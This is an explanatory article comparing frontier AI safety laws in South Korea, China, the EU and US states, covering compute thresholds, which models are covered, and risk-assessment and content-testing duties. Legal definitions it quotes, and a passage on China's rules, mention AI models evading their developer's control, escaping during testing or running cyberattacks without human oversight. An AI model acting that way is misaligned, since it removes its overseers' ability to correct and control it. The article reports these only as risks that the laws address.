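# Frontier AI safety obligations in national AI laws outside the EU and United States

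## Background: frontier models, kinds of legal rule, and the EU and US regimes

Frontier AI safety obligations are legal duties on the companies that develop the most capable AI models. A developer may have to test a model for dangerous abilities, control the risks, report serious incidents to a public authority and protect the model from theft. The European Union included a broad set of these duties in its AI Act in 2024, and California followed with a state law in 2025. South Korea's national law now has a tier for such models. China covers them through its rules on public AI services, and its government is preparing a general AI law.

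### Models, compute and the case for a special tier

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude, for example, can each draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. That level changes every few months, and a court would struggle to apply the definition directly, so legislators look for a measurable substitute.

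The usual stand-in is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For an ordinary language model, this is roughly six times the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (word fragments in the training text). A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. New York's statute covers models above 10^26 FLOP, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, so it would not cover this one.

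Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, regardless of how quickly they are performed. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. A cluster a tenth of the size would take ten times as long, but the resulting model would have the same legal status. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, which is much of its appeal to legislators. However, it is only a proxy for capability, and two models trained with equal compute can differ a good deal in what they can do.

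New York's law defines "catastrophic risk" to include a model that carries out a cyberattack with no human oversight, or that does something which would be murder, assault or theft if a person did it, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The definition also includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user in a way that materially increases the danger. California's statute, with which New York aligned some of its key definitions, also names expert-level help in making biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It addresses only large-scale harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident, or more than $1 billion in damage.

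Rules about particular uses of AI do not address these dangers well. A law on AI in hiring or medical devices applies once someone uses a system for that purpose, but a model that can help design a pathogen has that ability before anyone chooses a use for it. Only the developer can test for the ability and restrict it early. Few developers work at the frontier, so a duty aimed at them does not affect most of the industry.

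This reasoning is weakest in assuming that danger stays at the frontier. California's legislature acknowledged in the findings of its own statute, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may later pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Chinese regulation instead focuses on companies that offer AI services to the public, and largely exempts research and open-source release. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, describes an article in *Science* in which a group of Chinese legal and industry experts, including the lead drafters of two proposed AI laws, defend this focus on services. But they recommend "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, because people could misuse open-source versions to cause extreme harm.

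### Which texts bind

The rules on these models appear in documents with very different legal force, and China currently uses every kind. Statutes, which the national legislature passes, have the most force. China has no general AI statute. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, the statutory foundation consists of the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which were not written for AI but apply to it where networks or data are involved.

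In October 2025 China's legislature added an AI clause, Article 20, to the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. It directs the state to support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight. The clause sits in a chapter on the support and promotion of cybersecurity, and AI Safety in China reads it as a policy signal that creates no new binding obligations for developers. Legal 500 agrees that it contains no detailed duties but gives it more weight, because regulators can now cite a statute when they issue more specific AI rules. Both readings are sound, since Article 20 itself imposes no duties on companies but could support later measures that do.

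An administrative measure ranks below a statute. A ministry or regulator issues it, and it binds companies directly. Most of China's working AI law takes this form. The main example is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and other agencies and in force since 15 August 2023. Under these measures, providers of services offered to the public that can shape opinion or mobilise people must test the service (security assessment) and register it with the regulator (filing). South Korea's nearest equivalent is the enforcement decree, a government regulation that fills in the details of a particular statute. The government can amend a decree without a vote in the legislature.

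In China, the prefix of a technical standard shows whether it is mandatory. "GB" standards are mandatory, including GB 45438-2025 on labelling AI-generated content, which has applied since 1 September 2025. "GB/T" standards are only recommendations, but regulators and companies use them to judge whether a service complies with the binding rules. An important example is GB/T 45654-2025, on the basic security of generative AI services. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, it covers the security of training data and of the model itself, and gives guidance on filing with the authorities. A provider that needs to file therefore has strong practical reasons to follow the standard.

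Government guidance has even less force. For example, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework sets out principles and risks, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. It matters because it has already influenced later measures and standards.

An official draft is not binding, but it shows what a regulator intends. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on digital avatars and took comments until 6 May. China has not published an official draft of a general AI law. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, and the State Council (China's cabinet) promised in its May 2026 plan to "accelerate comprehensive legislation" on AI. DLA Piper notes that no details or timetable have followed.

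Scholars' drafts are the texts that foreign readers most easily mistake for a Chinese AI bill. The two best known come from groups led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and by academics at the China University of Political Science and Law. Both are complete proposals with chapters and articles, but neither has legal force.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act is a statute in this ranking, and it applies in all member states without further national legislation. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has two largely separate sets of rules, one for uses of AI, including "high-risk" systems in fields such as recruitment and medical devices, and one for models. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, have extra duties. They must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess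 and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission can also demand access to a model for testing and have a model withdrawn from the market. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes talks with providers as the preferred first step, with formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to meet the duties.

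A few days before those powers began, the EU made its first substantive amendment to the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. The rules will now apply to sensitive uses such as recruitment from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The regulation did not delay the systemic-risk duties or amend the articles that contain them (51 to 55), and the lawyer Sarah Pearce lists the general-purpose rules among those still on schedule.

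Two changes are relevant to frontier developers. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal legal act, because such codes have limited legal effect, according to the regulation's preamble. It now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The Commission's AI Office also became, with some exceptions, the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so the same authority oversees both the model and, for example, a chatbot built on it. Reports that Europe "delayed the AI Act" are therefore accurate for hospitals and employers but not for frontier developers.

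### The United States

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety, so the binding duties come from state laws. The first was California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. Amendments of 27 March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and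 Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that goes further than the other two by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Parts of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, but the requirements for audits and safety frameworks begin a year later.

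Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three state statutes are. Levi and colleagues see a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the statutes similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, since no frontier developer will stay out of all three states. The second view looks right for the definitions and the basic documents, but compliance staff will still notice differences, such as New York's much shorter deadline for incident reports. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, accepts mandatory transparency as the right starting point, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

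Congress could override many of these state laws. In June 2026 Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act, which Restrepo (2026) identifies as H.R. 9925 in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, was before the House by July. In September Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and also override state laws. All of these were still proposals in December 2026. For now, comparing South Korea or China with "the US rules"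 therefore means comparing them with California's rules, and from January 2027 with those of New York and Illinois as well.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act and its claim to be first

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025 as Law No. 20676, and some English-language sources therefore date its passage to January. One is the introduction to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the Act promotes the AI industry. Its regulatory part covers "high-impact" AI in fields such as energy and health care, the labelling of AI-generated content, and the safety of what English-language accounts usually call high-performance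 AI, the Korean counterpart of a frontier tier. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, calls this last group "large-scale advanced AI systems".

South Korea's safety duties for frontier AI took effect after those of the EU and California, although Korean officials presented them as a world first, as Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* for The Korea Herald. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, half a year before South Korea's parliament voted on its law, and the EU's systemic-risk duties began to apply more than five months before the Korean ones. California legislated later than South Korea, but its law took effect three weeks earlier.

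Enforcement does not support the claim either. In January 2026 the Commission could not fine anyone, and the Korean ministry in charge had announced a grace period of at least a year, with investigations and fines only in exceptional cases. The ministry also believed at the time that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria for the safety duties.

The narrower claim that South Korea was the first single country to put such duties in a national statute holds up against the EU and California, since the EU is a union of countries and California is a US state. The wider claim seems to rest on an incomplete picture of European law. Jie's article contrasts a European approach based on applications, such as health care and recruitment, with a Korean one based on technical thresholds. This describes the EU's high-risk rules but omits its rules for general-purpose models, which also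 use a training-compute threshold.

The table shows where the larger jurisdictions stood in December 2026. China is in the first group because its measures bind the provider of any frontier model offered to the Chinese public, although they contain no separate tier for such models.

| Group | Jurisdiction | Main instrument and status |
|---|---|---|
| Duties in force | European Union | AI Act: systemic-risk duties since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
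| Duties in force | South Korea | AI Basic Act: since 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least one year |
| Duties in force | China | Generative AI measures: since 15 August 2023; general AI law in preparation, no official draft published |
| Duties in force | United States (states) | California's SB 53: since 1 January 2026; New York's RAISE Act and the first parts of the Illinois law follow on 1 January 2027 |
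| Duties in draft | United States (federal) | Competing House and Senate proposals, several of which would override state laws |
| Duties in draft | Brazil | Bill 2338/2023, which the Senate approved in December 2024 |
| No binding duties | Japan | AI promotion act of 2025, without penalties for developers |
| No binding duties | United Kingdom | No AI statute; developers cooperate with government testing voluntarily |

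## Which models are covered

In South Korea, the EU and California, whether a model is covered depends first on how much computation was used to train it, while in China it depends first on whether a company offers a service to the public. The same model can therefore be subject to heavy duties in one place and none in another.

### South Korea's three conditions

In Korea, the duty comes from Article 32 of the AI Basic Act. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level that the government sets by decree. The enforcement decree sets that level at 10^26 FLOP and covers only systems that also use the most advanced AI technology and pose a risk of widespread and serious effects on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Separate rules on high-impact AI are in Articles 33 to 35 of the English edition by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026).

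A system must meet all three conditions, according to the ZDNet Korea report *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026). BSA, a trade association of software companies that includes OpenAI and Microsoft, reads the rule the same way in its *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), which it sent to the Ministry of Science and ICT in August. The International Trade Administration lists the same three conditions.

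Other English-language accounts are less reliable on this point. The law firm Cooley, writing as the Act took effect, gave only the compute test. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* described the tests as alternatives, so that a system could be covered either because of its compute or because it was "otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". Even BSA wrote in one later sentence that any AI above 10^26 FLOP is in scope. Some of the confusion probably comes from the draft decree of September 2025, which set the compute figure and left the remaining criteria for the minister to announce, as Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* (2025) explains. But that draft also joined the compute test and the other criteria with "and".

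The extra conditions can only reduce the number of models covered. Article 32 does not cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, however dangerous it proves to be, and it may not cover a model above 10^26 FLOP if that model's technology is no longer the most advanced. On a natural reading, models will stop being covered as they age, even if people still use them.

The condition about serious effects resembles the Act's definition of high-impact AI, which in CSET's translation also refers to human life, safety and fundamental rights. Unlike high-performance AI, high-impact AI must operate in a listed field, such as drinking water, nuclear facilities, loan assessment or the marking of schoolwork. A system can belong to both groups and be subject to both sets of duties, as Lee (2026) points out in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

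### What counts towards the Korean threshold, and for whom

The decree leaves the details to a safety notice, a binding ministerial rule that ranks below it. The ministry published first drafts of its notices and guidelines on 17 September 2025, according to Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines under the Framework Act* (2025). The draft guidelines listed three ways to measure cumulative compute: a theoretical estimate from model and data size, an empirical or statistical estimate, and a calculation from hardware logs.

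The safety notice was still a draft in August 2026. The draft counts any computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). Developers may leave out computation that made "no substantial contribution" to the AI's capabilities. This exclusion makes sense for a failed training run, but BSA objects that the draft does not define a substantial contribution. The objection is fair, since a developer just above the compute threshold would have a strong incentive to interpret the phrase in a way that excludes more computation.

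The draft also covers a company that turns someone else's AI into high-performance AI through a "substantial modification", another term the draft leaves undefined. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a customer fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26. If the modification counts as substantial and the other conditions hold, the customer takes on every duty under Article 32, including assessing risks from the original training, in which it took no part. The original developer, which used 97 per cent of the compute, has no duties under the article. BSA wants the customer to be responsible only for risks that its own modification creates.

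BSA also asks whether the duties apply to models or to systems. One language model can be used in hundreds of systems, from translation apps to chatbots. Training compute is a property of the model, but Article 32 refers to AI systems, so each product built on a covered model could in principle be regulated separately. Applying the duties to models, as BSA requests, would fit the compute test better and match the EU approach.

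South Korea's AI Basic Act defines an AI developer as a person who "develops and provides AI", as quoted by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. A company that trains a model but never provides it to anyone could therefore argue that it is not a developer under the Act. Eichen notes in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the Act expressly covers foreign companies whose systems may affect users in Korea. Some of these companies must also appoint a domestic representative. The Act exempts certain national security systems.

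### Has any model met the Korean test?

In September 2025 the ministry said that no Korean or foreign model had reached 10^26 FLOP, although it expected such models to appear, Asia Business Daily reported. It still held that view when the law took effect in January. Taken literally, the statement was probably already wrong in September, because Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, put Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But developers rarely publish their compute, so the ministry may have meant that no company had confirmed a figure above the threshold.

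Nobody appears to have publicly identified a covered model since then. BSA discussed the scope of Article 32 at length in August 2026, and 김 set out the conditions again in November, but neither named one. The tier may well apply to several American models by now, but nobody outside the ministry and the companies can tell from the public record.

When the ministry opened the draft decree for comment in November 2025, Korean civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", partly because the safety duties applied to so few systems, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). Industry groups, meanwhile, complained that the law would harm competitiveness. On Article 32, the civil society groups have the stronger argument, at least for Korean companies, whose models are far below the threshold.

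### China: the service is the trigger

Under Article 2, China's Interim Measures on generative AI apply to anyone who uses the technology to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. The Measures set no compute or capability threshold. Article 17 requires a security assessment and filing from services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity".

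China's filing requirement covers generative AI services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". A 2018 regulation on internet services applied that phrase to forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, livestreaming and other channels that let people express opinions or can move them to act together. A chatbot that answers one user at a time does not obviously fit this description, but in practice the regulator reads it broadly, and companies that launch a general chatbot for the Chinese public expect to file. A small model behind a popular app goes through the same procedure as a very large one.

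Article 2 also exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train the most capable model in the country and, without any assessment under the Measures, use it for its own research or software development, supply it to a bank for internal use, or sell access only to customers abroad. But the Measures treat access through a programming interface as a form of service, so the rules apply again if a business customer builds the model into a public app.

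This design suits the original purpose of the Measures, which was largely to control what the public reads and sees, but it is poorly suited to the dangers of frontier models. Someone can steal a model before its launch, and a model can escape its developer's control during testing. China's general cybersecurity and data laws still apply to the developer in both cases, but no Chinese rule imposes extra duties based on a model's capability.

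### The EU presumption and California's two tiers

The legal test in the EU is capability, and compute is evidence of it. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks.

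The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the factors the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation.

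The EU duties depend on a company placing the model on the EU market, and the Act excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before that point. Its preamble counts some internal uses as market placement, such as those essential to a product that others receive. The EU therefore leaves some models uncovered, as China does, but fewer, because selling a model only to businesses still counts as placing it on the market. The EU is also more lenient than the Korean draft towards companies that modify other companies' models. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the modifier normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The customer in the Korean example, who added about 3 per cent, would be far below that threshold.

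California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (in effect, a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

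The $500 million revenue threshold only separates the law's two tiers, though summaries often present it as a condition for the whole law. A start-up with no revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations still has to publish transparency reports and report critical incidents. A large developer's framework must also address catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, which neither the Chinese Measures nor, on its wording, the Korean Act clearly covers.

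### Ten times apart, and a total rather than a speed

Korea's compute threshold is ten times the EU's and the same as California's, although commentary often treats the Korean and EU thresholds as equal. A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens using 6 × 10^25 FLOP, would fall under the EU presumption but outside the Korean and Californian laws. Korea's law is narrower still, because a model above its threshold must also meet two other conditions, while the EU presumption requires only that a model exceed the threshold.

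The other frequent mistake is to read the threshold as a speed. Article 32 refers to cumulative computation, which is a total number of operations. Lee, however, writes that the decree defines high-performance AI by "10 to the power of 26 floating-point operations per second" and explains in a note that the unit measures the power of a computer. The mistake is easy to make because FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second. But if the threshold were a speed, no model could meet it, since reaching 10^26 operations per second would take 250 billion chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14.

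### Working out a model's compute

The usual estimate of training compute is C = 6 × parameters × training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters work on any one token. The formula then needs the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

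C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the Korean one. Using the total parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model under the EU presumption.

The estimate can be checked against the chip time DeepSeek reported for the main training run, about 2.66 million chip-hours. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 operations by that time gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of the chip's rated speed at standard precision. That is normal for a large training run, so the estimate is plausible.

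The formula also puts GLM-5, a newer Chinese model that Z.ai released in February 2026, below every compute threshold. GLM-5 has about 40 billion active parameters, and Z.ai says it was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which gives 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That figure covers only the main training run. If reinforcement learning and other later training added 46 per cent, GLM-5 would cross the EU threshold, so whether a model is covered can depend on which training the rules count. Korean models are further below the thresholds. LG's EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model released in 2025 and trained on 14 trillion tokens, comes to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

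| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU presumption | California frontier model | Korean compute condition | Chinese filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No | No | Yes, for DeepSeek's public chatbot |
| GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10^24 | No | No | No | Yes, for a public service in China |
| Imaginary model, 500 billion parameters | 6 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No | Only for a public service in China |
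| Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but two conditions remain | Only for a public service in China |

The two Chinese models in the table were among the strongest open-weight models of their time, but no foreign compute threshold covers either one. The Commission could still designate them, while South Korea and California have no equivalent power.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

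Compute has a combination of practical advantages that no other measure offers. Developers can estimate it in advance, so they can prepare for their duties before the dangerous capability exists. The calculation takes minutes, and an outsider with access to the hardware logs can check it. A high threshold also exempts small companies automatically, because reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours on the chips assumed above, which would cost $140 million at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute on these grounds as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look, but they do not think it should determine which safety measures a developer must take.

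Critics reply that compute thresholds are becoming less effective because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that pace, performance that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 about 27 months later, and a fixed threshold would miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

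Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, makes the problem worse. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost, and the compute that trained the large model does not count towards the small one. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its much larger reasoning model R1, and the result beat OpenAI's o1-mini on a well-known mathematics competition. New York's legislature tried to cover such models in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also applied to models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

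Reasoning at run time also weakens the link between training compute and capability. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have built models that work through a problem at length before they answer, and more thinking time brings better answers. None of that computation takes place during training. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker OpenAI model. If so, a rule based on training compute would rank the weaker model higher.

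These objections are not equally strong. Leading developers have tended to use efficiency gains for larger training runs, so the strongest models still usually exceed the threshold. Distillation also needs a strong teacher model, whose developer the law may already cover. But the objections do show that compute thresholds miss capable models just behind the frontier, and miss more of them each year. Hooker (2024) goes further in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to work.

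*One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, calls the Korean compute threshold blunt and prefers oversight based on performance. Performance tests are closer than compute to what legislators care about. But they require a finished or nearly finished model, and good tests of dangerous abilities are expensive. A regulator that relied on them alone would still need a simple rule for choosing which of thousands of models to test. Performance testing therefore works better after a compute filter than as a replacement for it.

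*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) proposes regulating companies, with a trigger based on features of the developer, such as its spending on AI research and development. Such a test would still work when developers use distillation or run-time reasoning, and it would cover models a company does not release. It would miss a small company that built a frontier model cheaply. California's revenue tier borrows from this approach, while China's rules and the EU's count of business users are based on a model's reach among the public.

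The EU combination looks the most robust of those in force, because the Commission can add a dangerous model below the threshold and a provider can argue that a harmless one above it should be excluded. California cannot make either adjustment case by case, but its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027. South Korea's test can currently only exclude models, though that could change soon. According to BSA, a working group that the ministry set up in March 2026 is expected to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion. On 3 August, ten legislators led by Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party proposed a bill that would let the state designate AI models that pose serious risks to national security or public safety (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). Its sponsors argue that the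 current law lacks an adequate system for managing such models.

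## Evaluation and risk management duties

Developers of covered models have very different duties in each jurisdiction. South Korea requires a continuing process for finding and reducing risks but sets no pass mark. China requires models to meet set pass marks on a test that mostly covers the content they produce. The EU requires developers to evaluate their models for large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons. California requires the largest developers to publish and follow their own safety plans.

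### South Korea: a process without a pass mark

Article 32 requires the developer of high-performance AI to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, and to run a risk management system that detects and deals with safety incidents. The developer must then submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

The Act leaves the method of compliance to the safety notice. The draft notice defines "risk" as the possibility and severity of harm to human life, physical safety or fundamental rights at any point in the life cycle. BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026) points out that fundamental rights under the Korean constitution include equality, privacy, free expression and property. A developer must therefore consider discriminatory answers as well as instructions for making a pathogen.

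Most of the practical detail is in guidelines that the ministry released on 22 January 2026, the day the law took effect. They are a reference to help companies comply, and the ministry can revise them as the law, the technology or the risks change, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines on AI* (2026). Eichen describes a process with three stages:

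1. **Identification.** The developer looks for systemic risks, errors, bias, security vulnerabilities and possible misuse. It draws on research, past incidents and red-team testing, in which testers attack the system as a hostile user would.
2. **Assessment.** People from several disciplines judge each risk by its severity, materiality, likelihood, frequency and manageability. They must be independent of the company's development, business and marketing teams.
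3. **Mitigation.** The developer ranks the risks and plans a response to each. More serious risks need a more demanding internal approval. The developer then repeats the assessment to check that the response worked.

The developer documents its assessments, updates them every quarter, and files the documents with the ministry. It makes the first filing within three months of finding that its AI is covered.

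If red-team testers got a covered model to write working code for an attack on a hospital network, the assessors would probably rate the severity as high. They would then estimate how many users could get the same result and how easily the developer could stop them. Management might approve a filter and closer monitoring of accounts, and the testers would then repeat the test. If one attempt in fifty still succeeded, the developer would have to decide for itself whether that rate was acceptable, because the process Eichen describes sets no fixed limit.

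The risk categories are also broad and do not single out biological weapons or cyberattacks, so two developers could comply after testing for quite different things. This flexibility helps companies that already follow another system, as the ministry seems to have intended. According to Baker Botts, the September 2025 drafts mapped the Korean duties to the EU AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, and Korean technical standards. But the flexibility also makes it hard for the ministry to compare developers' results.

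South Korea does not require outside testing, so assessors can be employees as long as they do not belong to the excluded teams. Article 30 of the Act supports verification and certification but does not require them before high-performance AI is released. In July 2026, the ministry and the Korea Internet and Security Agency published a guide to security red-teaming that defines targets across four layers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Korea Ministry of Science and ICT and Korea Internet and Security Agency* (2026). The guide gives companies a method, but the ministry will still mainly see what a developer chose to test and how it interpreted the results.

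BSA also raises a problem with the link between assessment and incident reporting. The draft notice treats an AI failure that turns a "risk" into actual harm as a reportable incident, with no clear minimum severity. BSA warns that companies could respond by assessing fewer risks. BSA represents companies that want lighter duties, but its point is a good one, because a safety law should not discourage companies from looking for problems. A severity threshold for incident reports would remove much of the incentive to assess fewer risks without narrowing the assessment duty.

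A company can also take on these duties by substantially modifying another developer's AI, which under the guidelines includes changing its architecture or fine-tuning it in a way that changes its risk profile. BSA notes that such a company usually cannot see the original training data or evaluation results. As BSA describes them, neither the Act nor the draft notice requires the original developer to share this information.

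On 25 June 2026, 12 legislators led by Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party proposed a bill that would add more specific duties for AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Companies would have to define an agent's permissions in advance and manage the security risks of connecting it to outside systems, 안 reported. The bill addresses a specific way of losing control of an AI system, a risk that Article 32's general wording leaves to the developer's judgment.

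### China: following a service through the security assessment

China's Interim Measures of 2023 require a security assessment for chatbots offered to the public, and the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets out the test, so companies can find out beforehand roughly what they have to pass. The standard, published in English translation as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Universities and state bodies helped draft it, as did some of the companies that take the test, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

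The assessment begins with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the provider checks a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. It repeats the check after collection, then filters all the data before training. To verify the filtering, people examine at least 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on), of which 96 per cent must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, of which 98 per cent must be clean.

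The provider then tests the model with a keyword library and three question banks that it compiles itself. The first bank contains questions meant to draw out harmful content, the second contains questions the model should refuse, and the third contains questions it should answer.

| Test material | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Minimum updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 200 for each of 8 risks to "socialist core values", 100 for each of 9 kinds of discrimination | Weekly |
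| Harmful content questions | 2,000 | 50 for each of those 17 risks, 20 for each of 14 others | Monthly |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 risks | Monthly |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 20 on each listed subject, such as China's political system, history, ethnicity and health | Monthly |

A model that refused every question about Chinese politics would avoid producing prohibited content, but it would fail the part of the test drawn from the bank of questions it should answer.

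Finally, the assessment covers how the provider runs the service. The provider must explain the service's limitations, handle complaints, employ enough people to monitor the service and suspend users who repeatedly enter prohibited material. It must also have a procedure for reassessing the model after an important update. The provider submits its assessment when it files the service, and the regulator can run its own tests before accepting the filing.

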